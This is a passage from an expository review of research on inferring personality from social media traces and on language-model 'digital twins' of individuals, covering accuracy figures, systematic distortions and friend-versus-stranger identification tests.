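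The headline correlations of 0.30 or 0.40 don't separate information about the individual from information about their demographic group. Settanni and colleagues found higher accuracy in studies that gave the computer demographic facts such as age and gender. Likes also reveal some of these facts, since Kosinski's formula predicted age from them with a correlation of 0.75. The formula could therefore give Ruth a typical score for older women because her Likes suggest she is one.

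Marengo and Settanni (2024), in *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, grouped the pages that 601 Italian Facebook users had liked over ten years into 20 topics. Openness correlated with liking artistic and cultural pages, and extraversion with liking nightclubs and restaurants. These correlations hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for gender, age and education. They were all small, however, averaging at most 0.15 in either direction, and neither agreeableness nor emotional stability had a correlation as large as 0.10 with any topic. A formula that combined the topics should do better than any single topic. The study's personality test was also very short, with two items per trait.

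Conscientious people in that study left fewer Likes than others. In Funder's terms, the trait reduces the availability of evidence about itself. Ruth, who is conscientious and has little patience for Facebook, might leave too few traces for any formula to use.

### Friends as the criterion

In *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, Gregory Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014) predicted personality from what people had written on Facebook instead of what they had liked, and checked the predictions against informants' reports as well as self-reports. (This is a different Park from the one whose team simulated people from interviews.) They counted words, phrases and topics in the status messages of 66,732 people, reduced these 51,060 features to 5,106, and used ridge regression to predict questionnaire scores. They then tested the formula on 4,824 other people. Words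 such as "party" and "love" were associated with high predicted extraversion, and "computer", "book" and "apparently" with low.

Facebook friends had rated 745 of the people in the test sample. The table gives the correlations between the three sources.

| Trait | Formula and self | Friend and self | Formula and friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
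| Extraversion | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Agreeableness | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The formula's scores correlated at 0.24 with the friends' ratings, compared with 0.39 for the self-ratings it had learned from. But people's own ratings correlated with their friends' at only 0.32, so 0.24 is not a bad result. If the formula had learned only how people see themselves, its link with the friends' ratings would run entirely through the self-ratings, and the expected correlation would be about 0.39 × 0.32, or 0.12. The actual figure is twice that, which suggests that the formula picked up something that friends also notice.

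Two other explanations are possible. Questionnaires measure people's self-image imperfectly, and this alone would explain the difference if the questionnaires' reliability were about 0.52. That is low, but the retest reliability for openness in Kosinski's short questionnaire was 0.50. The friends may also have read the same status messages that the formula used. A stronger test would use informants who know the person only offline.

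Gregory Park and colleagues think the friends' ratings agreed so little with the self-ratings because they used two items per trait. In other studies, ratings by people who know the target well usually correlate with self-ratings at between 0.40 and 0.60. The formula's average correlation with self-ratings was higher when the target had answered a longer questionnaire, at 0.41 for 100 items compared with 0.34 for 20. Averaging the formula's prediction with the friend's rating raised the correlation with self-ratings to 0.45, so each contributed information that the other lacked.

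The formula did not separate traits well. Its predictions of conscientiousness and agreeableness correlated with each other at 0.44, compared with 0.17 for people's own scores. This may be because both traits are associated with using words like "great" and "wonderful" and with not swearing. The formula may therefore rate a cheerful writer as both kind and reliable, and Ruth's dry messages could lower her scores on both traits.

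Gregory Park and colleagues suggest training future formulas on informants' ratings for traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, where people may not be the best judges of themselves. That would change what the formula is trained to predict, whereas comparing a finished formula's predictions with informants' ratings only changes how researchers evaluate it.

### Language models as readers

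A language model can estimate someone's traits from their posts without any training on questionnaire scores. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to do this with Facebook status updates. The models' estimates correlated with self-reports at 0.29 on average, similar to formulas that researchers had trained for the purpose. The estimates were more accurate for women and younger people on several traits. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 for GPT-4's estimates from other written text.

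Di Cursi and colleagues tested whether giving a model a user's posts improved its answers. They took 125 myPersonality users with at least 25 posts each and had GPT-4, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B complete the 60-item questionnaire in each user's place. They compared the resulting trait scores with those the same models produced without posts, and with scores drawn at random from the distribution in a large survey.

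The posts helped in some cases but not others. For agreeableness, they cut Llama's average error from 1.33 points to 0.68 on the five-point scale when it answered all the questions at once. For openness, with one question at a time, GPT-4's error fell from 0.58 to 0.50. Gemma did slightly better without the posts (0.47) than with them (0.49). The models often beat the random draws, but that is easy to do. If people's scores follow a bell curve, a random draw from the same curve has an average error about 41% larger than guessing the mean for everyone.

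Errors were also larger for unusual people. GPT-4's error for openness was low overall, at 0.50, but it was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The median user in this sample scored 4.25 out of 5 on openness, so a model that predicts high openness for everyone will be nearly right about most of them.

These findings may seem to conflict with the correlation of 0.29 that Peters and Matz reported, but a correlation of that size allows only a small improvement in accuracy. Compared with guessing the mean for everyone, even the best possible use of such evidence reduces the typical error by a factor of

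√(1 − 0.29²) ≈ 0.96

or about 4%. The same arithmetic explains much of the trouble with extreme people. When the evidence is weak, the predictions with the smallest errors stay close to the average. With a correlation of 0.29, someone two standard deviations above the mean would on average get a prediction only 2 × 0.29², or about 0.17, standard deviations above it. Bolder predictions would identify more of the unusual people but would also make more ordinary people look unusual. A model could therefore be somewhat useful for ranking a thousand people by openness and almost useless for estimating how open Ruth is.

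More text didn't reliably help. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 progressively longer portions of the six longest collections of posts, its errors sometimes fell, sometimes rose and sometimes stayed flat. A sample of six people is too small to be conclusive, but the result fits Funder's distinction between the amount of information and its relevance.

All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and three were small even for their time. Di Cursi and colleagues expect that newer proprietary models may do better, especially with long texts. But the results may also be inflated, because part of the myPersonality data is on public websites with the trait scores attached, and any model trained on those pages would have had an unfair advantage.

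More recent results are encouraging, but they come from different material. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026) tested how well models such as ChatGPT and Claude could rate people's personalities from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' ratings matched self-reports about as well as ratings by friends and family usually do, or better. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, the ratings also predicted people's emotions, stress and social behaviour, and whether they had received a mental health diagnosis. However, *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that models without special training did worst at scoring open-ended answers, and that agreement with self-reports rose as researchers adapted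 the models to the task.

It is hard to tell how much of the better performance comes from the models and how much from the material. Someone asked to say whatever is on their mind probably reveals more about their thoughts and feelings than someone posting holiday photographs. Running the same models on both kinds of material from the same people would help separate the two effects.

### What five scores leave out

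Even perfect trait scores would describe Ruth only in outline. On a questionnaire with twelve items per trait, ratings from 1 to 5 can add up to the middle score of 36 in more than 19 million ways. Most of those combinations would be very strange, but many are plausible. For example, a tidy but unreliable person may get the same total as an untidy but completely dependable one.

Gregory Park and colleagues could examine the narrower parts of each trait for 348 people who had answered a 336-item questionnaire. The conscientiousness score predicted from language correlated at 0.29 with striving for achievement but at only 0.08 with cautiousness, although both are parts of conscientiousness. Dutifulness, the part closest to Ruth's refusal to change the mark, correlated at 0.19 with predicted conscientiousness and at 0.26 with predicted agreeableness. So the formula gave some indication of who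 considered themselves dutiful, but this showed up partly in the score for agreeableness instead of conscientiousness.

Di Cursi and colleagues also tested the reverse, giving the models each person's true Big Five scores and asking them to fill in the questionnaire accordingly. Only GPT-4 did this convincingly, and mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. A builder with accurate trait scores for Ruth can't assume that a language model will use them correctly.

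Some researchers have questioned whether five traits are the right summary for this kind of data. In *Latent human traits in the language of social media*, Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues (2018) derived traits from people's Facebook language instead of starting from the Big Five. These traits might capture differences that the questionnaires overlook, but researchers would need separate evidence about the people to know whether the traits represent lasting dispositions or just writing habits.

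Researchers have studied values much less than traits. Of the 38 papers that Settanni and colleagues reviewed, 26 concerned personality and two concerned personal values. Traces predict traits moderately well, but this finding can't be assumed to hold for values.

### Self-presentation and the design of platforms

Psychologists who study the traces people leave in their surroundings distinguish identity claims from behavioural residue. An identity claim is a deliberate statement about oneself, such as a poster on the wall. Behavioural residue is what someone's actions leave behind unintentionally, such as a pile of unwashed cups. Ruth's post about a prize-winning pupil is an identity claim, while the time she wrote it, six in the morning, is behavioural residue.

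In *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?*, Wu and Zheng (2019) tested how far status updates mislead strangers about the writer's personality. They collected the 20 latest updates of 123 Chinese students on the social networks WeChat and QQ, and had 14 to 16 strangers judge each student from them. The students wished to appear more conscientious and more open than they rated themselves. Even so, the strangers' average ratings correlated with the students' self-ratings at 0.27 for both extraversion and neuroticism. The correlation was weakest for conscientiousness, at 0.17, and could have been due to chance. Conscientiousness was also the trait on which the students' wishes differed most from their self-ratings.

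Exaggeration spoils a ranking only when some people exaggerate more than others, such as when an unreliable colleague constantly writes about working hard and Ruth, who does work hard, never mentions it. Gregory Park and colleagues cite earlier research finding that social media users typically present their true selves rather than idealised versions, so the problem may often be mild.

Impressions of a person also depend on the form of the material. In *The self online*, Wang, Khuu and Jivotovski (2023) showed the Facebook updates of 158 American students to two groups of viewers. One group saw only the text, while the other also saw the pictures and links. Both groups' impressions differed from the students' views of themselves. The viewers who saw everything were more accurate, but those who saw only the text agreed more with each other.

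Platforms influence what people record. Wang and colleagues note that posts which disclose more tend to attract more comments and Likes, which encourages people to write more of them. Some of the openness in an archive may therefore be a response to the audience. Privacy could matter too. On WeChat, two of Ruth's friends who don't know each other can't see each other's comments on her posts, and Wu and Zheng suggest that this may let people present themselves more realistically. But Settanni and colleagues found no significant difference in how well traces predicted personality between platforms where posts are public by default and those where only friends see them.

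A platform's buttons also limit what its data can contain. The Like button that Kosinski and colleagues studied recorded only approval. A 0 in their table could mean that someone disliked a page, had never seen it or didn't bother to click. Ruth might refuse on principle to support a charity that her friends admire, and her row would look the same as if she had never heard of it.

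## How well do language models answer as a particular person?

Answering as a particular person would is much harder than estimating five traits from their posts. Two research teams have tested language models on this with large numbers of people, and their conclusions sound very different. Park and colleagues found that a model given someone's interview and survey answers can predict many of that person's other answers. Peng and colleagues compared "digital twins" to funhouse mirrors. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team asked and how it scored the answers, but some of it is real.

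### The interview study

A survey firm recruited Park's 1,052 participants, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. The script for their two-hour interviews came from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study, so the team could not tailor the script to its later tests. It starts with the participant's life story, then covers topics such as work, health and race. The interviewer also added follow-up questions of its own, about 82 per interview.

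The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, played five games for money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

Some survey questions nearly repeated questions from the interview, such as whether the participant's mother had worked. A language model compared all 54,694 possible pairs of survey and interview questions, and people checked the pairs it flagged and a sample of the rest. The team then removed 27 survey questions, which left 150. The model given interviews scored 69.4% without the removed questions and would have scored 72.4% with them.

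The 85% figure from the 2024 version of the study is still widely quoted. It is the model's agreement with participants' answers divided by participants' agreement with their own answers when retested, not the share of answers the model got right. It also came from an older language model, GPT-4o, whereas the 2026 revision uses Claude Opus 5.5. Several of the study's authors founded companies that simulate human behaviour after collecting the data but before making these revisions.

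### What each kind of material added

The table shows how well Claude Opus 5.5 predicted participants' answers from different material. For traits and games, the figures are average errors, so lower is better.

| Material in the prompt | Survey answers matched | Error on traits (scale 1 to 5) | Error in games (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Paragraph by the participant | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
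| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| *No model: commonest or average answer* | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| *Participants two weeks later* | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The participants' own paragraphs were surprisingly unhelpful. The team had asked them to describe themselves as they might to a stranger, and one wrote about coming from New York, liking sports and nature, and loving time with family. Such details do little to help predict someone's views on the courts or the death penalty. The five demographic facts included the participant's ideology and party, which are more informative about those views.

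Interviews and surveys were equally good predictors overall, but interviews better predicted people's background, work, religion and well-being, while survey answers better predicted their attitudes. Using both raised the score by about three points.

Fine-tuning on other participants' data further raised the accuracy of an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 69.0% to 75.2%. When the researchers trained it with demographic facts alone, it reached 62.2%, so the training helped far more when the model also had rich material about each person.

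A newer language model helped less than one might expect. With demographic facts, accuracy rose from 56.2% for GPT-4o to 60.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. With interviews it rose from 65.6% to 69.4%. Both figures went up by about four points, so the interviews added roughly nine points in each case. The newer model seems to be better at guessing people's answers in general, without being better at learning from what a particular person said. (The team also changed the prompts between the two analyses, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

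### How a model uses an interview

Sometimes a model can find the answer in the participant's transcript. Claude Opus 5.5 searched the transcripts of 200 participants for passages that stated or implied their answer to each survey question. It found 10.5% of the answers stated, and 41.4% either stated or implied. For example, one participant said, "I've been on disability for about 17 years", which makes it very unlikely that they have a supervisor at work.

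The interview transcripts best covered facts and people's descriptions of themselves, at about 70% of each. They covered only about a quarter of political, social and moral attitudes, which interviewees almost never stated outright. Even when an answer was neither stated nor clearly implied in the transcript, the model given interviews was five points more accurate than the one given demographic facts, and Park's team does not yet know why.

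The researchers also tested the model with a random 80% of each transcript removed. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the remaining fifth kept about three quarters of the interview's advantage over demographic facts. When they instead replaced the transcript with bullet points that preserved its content but not the speaker's wording, accuracy was 68.7%. The model therefore relied mostly on the interview's content and hardly at all on its wording, though wording would matter much more for a model that had to write as the person does.

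This doesn't show that a 24-minute interview would work as well as a two-hour one. A random fifth of a long interview still includes fragments on many topics, some of which a short interview would have to skip. The averages could also hide serious losses for individuals. If Ruth spent three minutes of her two hours on the governor's son, a random cut would probably remove the whole story, and her model might still do nearly as well on the survey.

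### Why the games were hard to predict

In one game, participants divided $5 between themselves and someone who had no say. In another, four players each decided how much of $4 to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and split equally among the players. The other games tested trust and cooperation in similar ways. Participants could earn up to $10 extra, so being generous cost them real money.

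Richer material did not reduce the models' errors in these games. None of the prompted models was clearly better than predicting the average choice for everybody. Interviews helped slightly with identifying the more generous players. Within each game, the correlation across people was 0.11 with interviews and 0.04 with demographic facts. Both were far below the 0.44 that participants reached when they played again.

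Part of the problem is that people's choices were unstable. In a subset of 200 participants, they repeated their choice 53% of the time, compared with 80% for survey answers. This instability can't be the whole explanation, because people's first choices still predicted their second choices much better than any model did.

The interviews also contained little relevant evidence. No interviewee said how they would play, and the model found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. They propose adding questions about how the person would divide money, or records of what the person has done.

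The models were also too self-interested, favoring the choices that earn a player the most money. Fine-tuning made them too generous instead.

### Eight distortions

A model can predict many individual answers correctly and still produce the wrong pattern of answers across a whole sample. Park and colleagues measured eight such distortions that earlier researchers had reported. The last column shows how much of the gap between the demographic model and real people closed when the model received interviews and survey answers.

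| Distortion | Demographic facts | Interview and surveys | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong averages (error in standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Too little variety (spread relative to people's) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Wrong mix of answers (distance in answer options) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Answers too closely linked (average correlation between questions) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
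| Too few dimensions (variation that one dimension captures) | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Attitudes too close to ideology (average correlation) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Experimental effects too large (multiple of the real effect) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Too much rational self-interest in games (index) | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median share closed was 53.5%. For the fine-tuned model it was 69.3%, although that model did no better on self-interest.

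The three rows about links between answers matter for anyone whose views don't all fit one ideology. Suppose Ruth opposes private schools and supports strict immigration rules. A model that ties every attitude to ideology will predict her second opinion from the first and get it wrong. Some of the excess correlation may arise because the models gave the same survey answer 95% of the time when the researchers ran them twice. People's answers vary more at random, which weakens the correlations between them.

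The inflated effects are mainly a problem for researchers. In one experiment, participants read that a nursing-home worker had switched patients' medicines, either deliberately or by accident. The participants then chose their next task. Those who read that the switch was deliberate more often chose a task about blame and punishment. The effect size was 0.41 among the participants, 0.81 among models given interviews and surveys, and 2.52 among models given demographic facts. A researcher who used 0.81 to plan a study would recruit 25 people per group, but the real effect requires 94.

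### Twin-2K-500 and 19 new studies

Peng's team built its models from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia, Gui and colleagues created for this purpose (*Database Report*, 2025). It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions, given over four sessions that took about two and a half hours in total. More than half the questions concern personality. The others cover demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, common errors of judgment and willingness to buy products.

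Peng and colleagues report that the first digital twins reached a scaled accuracy of 72% on questions held out from the dataset, which was 88% of the participants' own retest accuracy. However, the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects seen in people. The tests also used well-known experiments, which the language model might have encountered during training.

For a harder test, the team invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and 1,784 of them took part in at least one study. The outcomes included whether participants would share a particular article, apply for a particular job or accept an algorithm that screens job applicants. Many questions came from unpublished research. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with all of that person's earlier answers.

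| Information in the prompt | Scaled accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| *No model: random answers* | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins were no more accurate than twins given only demographic facts. The difference of 0.002 could easily be due to chance. Their correlation across people was higher, but only about 0.20. In Funder's simplified case, a correlation of that size would put 60 of every 100 people in the correct half, compared with 57 for the demographic twins. The twins' average answers were about as far from the real averages as the average of eight to ten randomly chosen people would typically be.

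The correlations were higher for questions about cognitive skills, technology, personality and conflict, and lower for politics and for topics where people want to make a good impression. The 2025 preprint by Peng, Gui and colleagues, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, reported that 128 of the 164 correlations were significantly positive. The version published in *Science Advances* in 2026 corrects for testing many outcomes at once, which reduces the count to 97.

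Changing the setup made little difference. The team tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini and a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, but the best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off. A summary about a tenth as long as the full answers worked about as well, much as Park's shortened interviews did.

### Five ways the twins went wrong

The team then looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions. This list is more tentative than the main results because the team preregistered its outcomes and its use of correlation but not this analysis.

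The twins' answers varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes, which Peng and colleagues call insufficient individuation. This isn't always a fault, since the most accurate guesses stay near the average when the evidence is weak. If the correlation with people's answers is 0.20, the guesses with the smallest squared errors would have 20% of the human spread. A model that gives a single answer therefore can't always be as varied as people and as accurate as possible.

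Peng's team also argues that the twins rely on stereotypes. On average, full twins differed from demographic twins by 13.2% of the scale and from their human counterparts by 25.2%. This suggests stereotyping, but both kinds of twin use the same language model and share its errors, so they would resemble each other somewhat even if the full twins made good use of the personal material. The higher correlation shows that the full twins made some use of it.

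Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance, a pattern Peng's team calls representation bias. People in some groups may answer less consistently, which would make them harder to predict. In Park's study, accuracy differed by 6.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups when models were given demographic facts, and by 2.7 points when they were given interviews and surveys. Participants' own retest consistency differed by 3.5 points between education groups, so the 2.7-point accuracy gap was no larger than the gap in consistency. Peng's team had no retest for its new questions, so it couldn't make this comparison.

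The twins' answers also leaned in particular directions. Compared with their human counterparts' answers, they showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm. The twins also rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. Peng's team calls this ideological bias, which is different from a bias towards one party. Park and colleagues looked for a liberal or conservative lean and found almost none.

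Finally, the twins were hyper-rational, meaning that they knew too much and reasoned too well to match the people they represented. They answered factual questions almost perfectly and avoided several common errors of judgment, except in familiar experiments. For example, people tend to stay with an option that has already been selected for them, and the twins showed this "default effect" strongly in a famous version of the experiment but not in an unpublished one. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the famous version. If so, a model can reproduce a human weakness from published results without being able to predict when people will show it.

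### Why the two teams disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because the two teams report different kinds of correlation. Park's 0.83 for personality with interviews is a correlation across each person's traits, while Peng's 0.20 is a correlation across people. When calculated across people, Park's figure for traits falls to 0.56, and its figure for the games is 0.11, below Peng's average.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same pattern within a single dataset. They tested several language models on 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations within each person were medium to large.

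The gap between 0.56 and 0.20 most likely comes from the questions. The General Social Survey has run for decades, so a language model has probably been trained on a lot of text about how Americans' answers to it correlate. Park's prompts also included answers to closely related questions. For instance, when the model predicted someone's view of sex before marriage, the prompt could include that person's view of sex between young teenagers. Peng's twins, by contrast, had to use answers to personality tests and puzzles to predict things such as whether someone would share a particular news article.

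The answers in Twin-2K-500 may not help much in predicting responses to the new questions. Peng's team trained a standard statistical method on up to 650 participants' real answers to each new question, together with the same background data, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins' correlation of 0.20 looks less poor when compared with that result instead of a perfect 1.

The choice of language model probably matters less. GPT-4o, the older model in Park's study, gained nine points from the interviews, and Peng's team saw no improvement with GPT-5. Zhang and Ma's newer models, including Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, were about as accurate on the Twin-2K-500 tasks as the original twins. Survey answers alone did just as well as interviews in Park's study, so the interview isn't essential either.

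In both studies, the language model did about as well as a statistical method trained on answers from roughly 200 people. Peng's twins matched the correlation of a method trained on about 180 people's answers to the question. In Park's study, a similar method trained on 200 people matched 69.8% of survey answers, slightly more than the language model did with either surveys or interviews.

They both also found hyper-rationality, as did Zhang and Ma. In one of their tasks, people guess how many countries Africa has after seeing a number that pulls their guesses up or down. Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, for 99.95% of its twins. In another, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk but protects against a larger one, while between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused, depending on the model. DeepSeek V4-Flash was best at reproducing human biases, with 11 of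 16 effects, while the other models reproduced between five and seven.

Park's and Peng's results still conflict in two ways. Personal material added 12 points to the accuracy of Park's models but almost nothing to that of Peng's. Park's fullest models also resembled their targets more than they resembled a generic model, while Peng's were closer to the generic model. The two studies asked different questions, which could explain both conflicts, but nobody can be sure until the same model answers both sets. Peng's data are public, so another team could test Claude Opus 5.5 on them.

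### Do the answers fit together as a person's do?

A model's answers could each be reasonably accurate and still not measure what a person's answers measure. Psychologists face a similar problem when they translate a questionnaire. Even if the translation produces sensible answers, they need to check that the questions still group together in the same way and that a high score still means the same thing.

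Zhang and Ma applied this check to twins' answers on the Big Five. They drew one network from people's answers, linking questions if people who agreed with one tended to agree with the other, and a second network from the twins' answers. They then tested whether the questions formed the same five groups in both networks (configural invariance) and whether each question was tied to its group as strongly in one network as in the other (metric invariance).

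The twins partly passed the first test. Gemma 4 always reproduced the five expected groups on one questionnaire, but other models often misplaced some questions, especially those about openness. No set of twins passed the second test on that questionnaire. For more than half the questions, the link between the question and its group differed significantly between the twins and people, and it was often stronger among the twins.

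The twins therefore tend to be more consistent than the people they represent. Suppose Ruth worries a lot but is rarely moody. Worry and moodiness both count towards neuroticism, and a model that links them too strongly will make her moody as well. Her neuroticism score will then be too high, and even if another error happens to correct the score, the model will still misrepresent her. Park's team found that the links between people's social and political attitudes were exaggerated in the same way.

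The relevance of the material mattered more than its quantity. Models given only the earlier answers most closely related to the Big Five did nearly as well as those given everything. Zhang and Ma also tried to correct the twins' answers using real answers from a quarter or half of the participants. The best corrections brought the twins' trait scores closer to people's own, but correcting the average for each question did little to identify which people would agree more strongly with that question.

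The twins were also insensitive to time. Zhang and Ma used a study in which the same people answered questions repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and told the models the date or what was happening then. The models usually identified the period, but their predictions barely improved. If Ruth's daughter wants to know what her mother would have said in 2019, putting the year in the prompt may not be enough.

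### One model for many similar people

Anacreon, a system by Dahiya of the company Semilattice, trains a separate model for each group of similar people instead of describing each person to one general model. Dahiya calls this a mixture of minds.

Anacreon starts with people who have written a lot in public. It trains a program to recognise which passages come from the same author, then groups other people's writing with the starting author it most resembles. It fine-tunes a separate version of Gemma 4, a fairly small open-weight model, for each group. Dahiya kept 400 of these models. Before answering, a model writes a short account of the emotions the question might provoke, which Dahiya calls a chain of emotion.

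The training also includes survey questions that a language model extracts from people's writing. For example, it can turn a shopkeeper's complaint about card fees into a multiple-choice question with a known answer. About 90% of the extracted rating questions had positive answers, so Dahiya included each opinion twice, once worded positively and once negatively. The trained models' answers were still slightly too positive.

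In a test on small merchants who take card payments, the median cluster had a scaled accuracy of 0.775. Dahiya calls this the state of the art, since Peng's twins scored 0.748 and the original Twin-2K-500 twins 0.717. But the merchants answered different questions from the people in those studies, and Dahiya accepts that the comparison is only indicative. Random answers scored 0.629 on Peng's questions, so the 0.027 lead over Peng's twins could easily reflect how hard the questions were. A language model also inferred the test answers from what people had written, and it could have misread them.

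Dahiya aims for Anacreon to describe how a segment of customers tends to respond, not to model one person, and pools people's writing partly to protect their privacy. Guesses based on a cluster of retired teachers who write like Ruth might be good for her, but they would be the same for everyone else in the cluster.

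## Can friends tell the model from the person?

Survey scores cover only the questions a researcher thought to ask. In another kind of test, people who know the target chat with the model, or read its replies next to the target's own, and try to pick out the real person.

The idea comes from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with hidden partners. Researchers usually use it to test whether a machine can pass for a human, and language models now often can. In one study that Wellyanto and colleagues cite, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when its prompt gave it a fictional persona to play. That study didn't test whether the model resembled a particular person. Even if a model of Ruth resembled her closely, a judge might still recognize it as a machine, for instance because it couldn't say that it was raining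 in her town.

Brunet proposes a simple score for judges who choose between the person and the model:

distinguishing advantage = |2 × share of correct choices − 1|

A judge who guesses scores 0 on average over many choices, and one who is always right scores 1. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so a judge who is always wrong also scores 1. That judge can tell the model from the person but mistakes each for the other.

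### An early test with a philosopher

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without choosing the best ones. Then 425 participants tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

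Experts on Dennett's work picked Dennett's own answer 51% of the time, readers of philosophy blogs 48%, and ordinary participants about 20%, the rate expected from guessing. Knowledge of the subject helped a lot, but even the experts chose a machine's answer almost half the time. Some of the model's answers matched Dennett's style but not his views.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues stress that this was not a Turing test, because the participants read finished answers and couldn't question the model. The experts also knew Dennett mainly as an author, and a friend might have noticed different things. But the questions concerned matters Dennett had thought about for decades, which is rare in the tests that followed.

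### Friends and strangers

Guo and colleagues compared friends with strangers in what they call the Individual Turing Test. Their volunteer answered 60 questions, half everyday chat and half about opinions and preferences. Five versions of the model answered the same questions. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the six replies to each question by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Five strangers did the same after reading a short profile of the volunteer's education, work and background.

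The acquaintances put the volunteer's real reply first most often, and significantly more often than the reply from the best version of the model. The strangers put replies from some versions first at least as often as the real one, and they significantly preferred one version's reply to it. By Brunet's measure, the strangers could therefore tell that version from the volunteer, but they mistook it for the real person. They may have expected a considered answer, while the volunteer's friends expected a blunt one.

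The strangers' results show that asking people who have never met the target whether a model is a good likeness can be misleading. But the sample was very small. The statistical tests also treated each comparison as independent, although the same few people made all of them, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest.

### Manner and opinions come apart

Guo and colleagues' five versions used the volunteer's messages in different ways. One used only fine-tuning, two used only retrieval, and two used both. Retrieval means searching the archive for relevant material. The combined versions did best with the acquaintances, followed by fine-tuning alone and then retrieval alone. In head-to-head comparisons, combining the two methods beat retrieval alone 69% of the time and fine-tuning alone 61% of the time.

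In the replies to a question about films, as in those about big cities, fine-tuning captured the volunteer's manner, and retrieval helped more with opinions. The fine-tuned model replied in a few words that it liked mysteries and science fiction, then asked the question back. The retrieval model named *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like the volunteer. The combined model briefly mentioned *Interstellar*. Since the replies name different favourites, a specific answer isn't necessarily correct.

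The language model had 7 billion parameters, which was small even when the study appeared in March 2026. A larger model might use the retrieved messages better and need less fine-tuning to sound natural, which would make the division less sharp.

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) found a similar division with more people. They built models of 12 people and recruited 114 judges who knew them at least slightly. Each judge chatted for three minutes with a single partner, either the real person or a model, then said which it was. Some chats began with a general topic, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others with a personal one, such as a favourite holiday. Judges also rated their partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human).

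| Partner | Judged to be the real person | Rating on general topics | Rating on personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 42% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, with memory | 44% | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| The real person | 71% | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The prompted models had a sample of the person's chat and the same kind of memory as the last Llama model, but their replies were too polished and enthusiastic. Fine-tuning a much smaller model worked better. Adding a memory that summarised the person's past conversations and looked up relevant ones seemed to help on personal topics. It seemed to hurt slightly on general ones, where the model sometimes forced remembered details into the chat. Both differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

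Judges who rarely texted the person had trouble identifying them, even when the two were siblings or close friends. Texting frequency significantly predicted accuracy, but closeness did not. This suggests that the test partly measures knowledge of how someone types. Ruth's oldest friend might do badly on it if the two always talk on the phone.

Some judges also identified the models by asking about the latest Super Bowl halftime show or the local weather. This shows that the partner is a machine without up-to-date information, but not that it is unlike the target. A web search could fix this without making the model more faithful. Brunet recommends giving judges separate instructions for detecting a machine and for detecting a poor imitation of the target.

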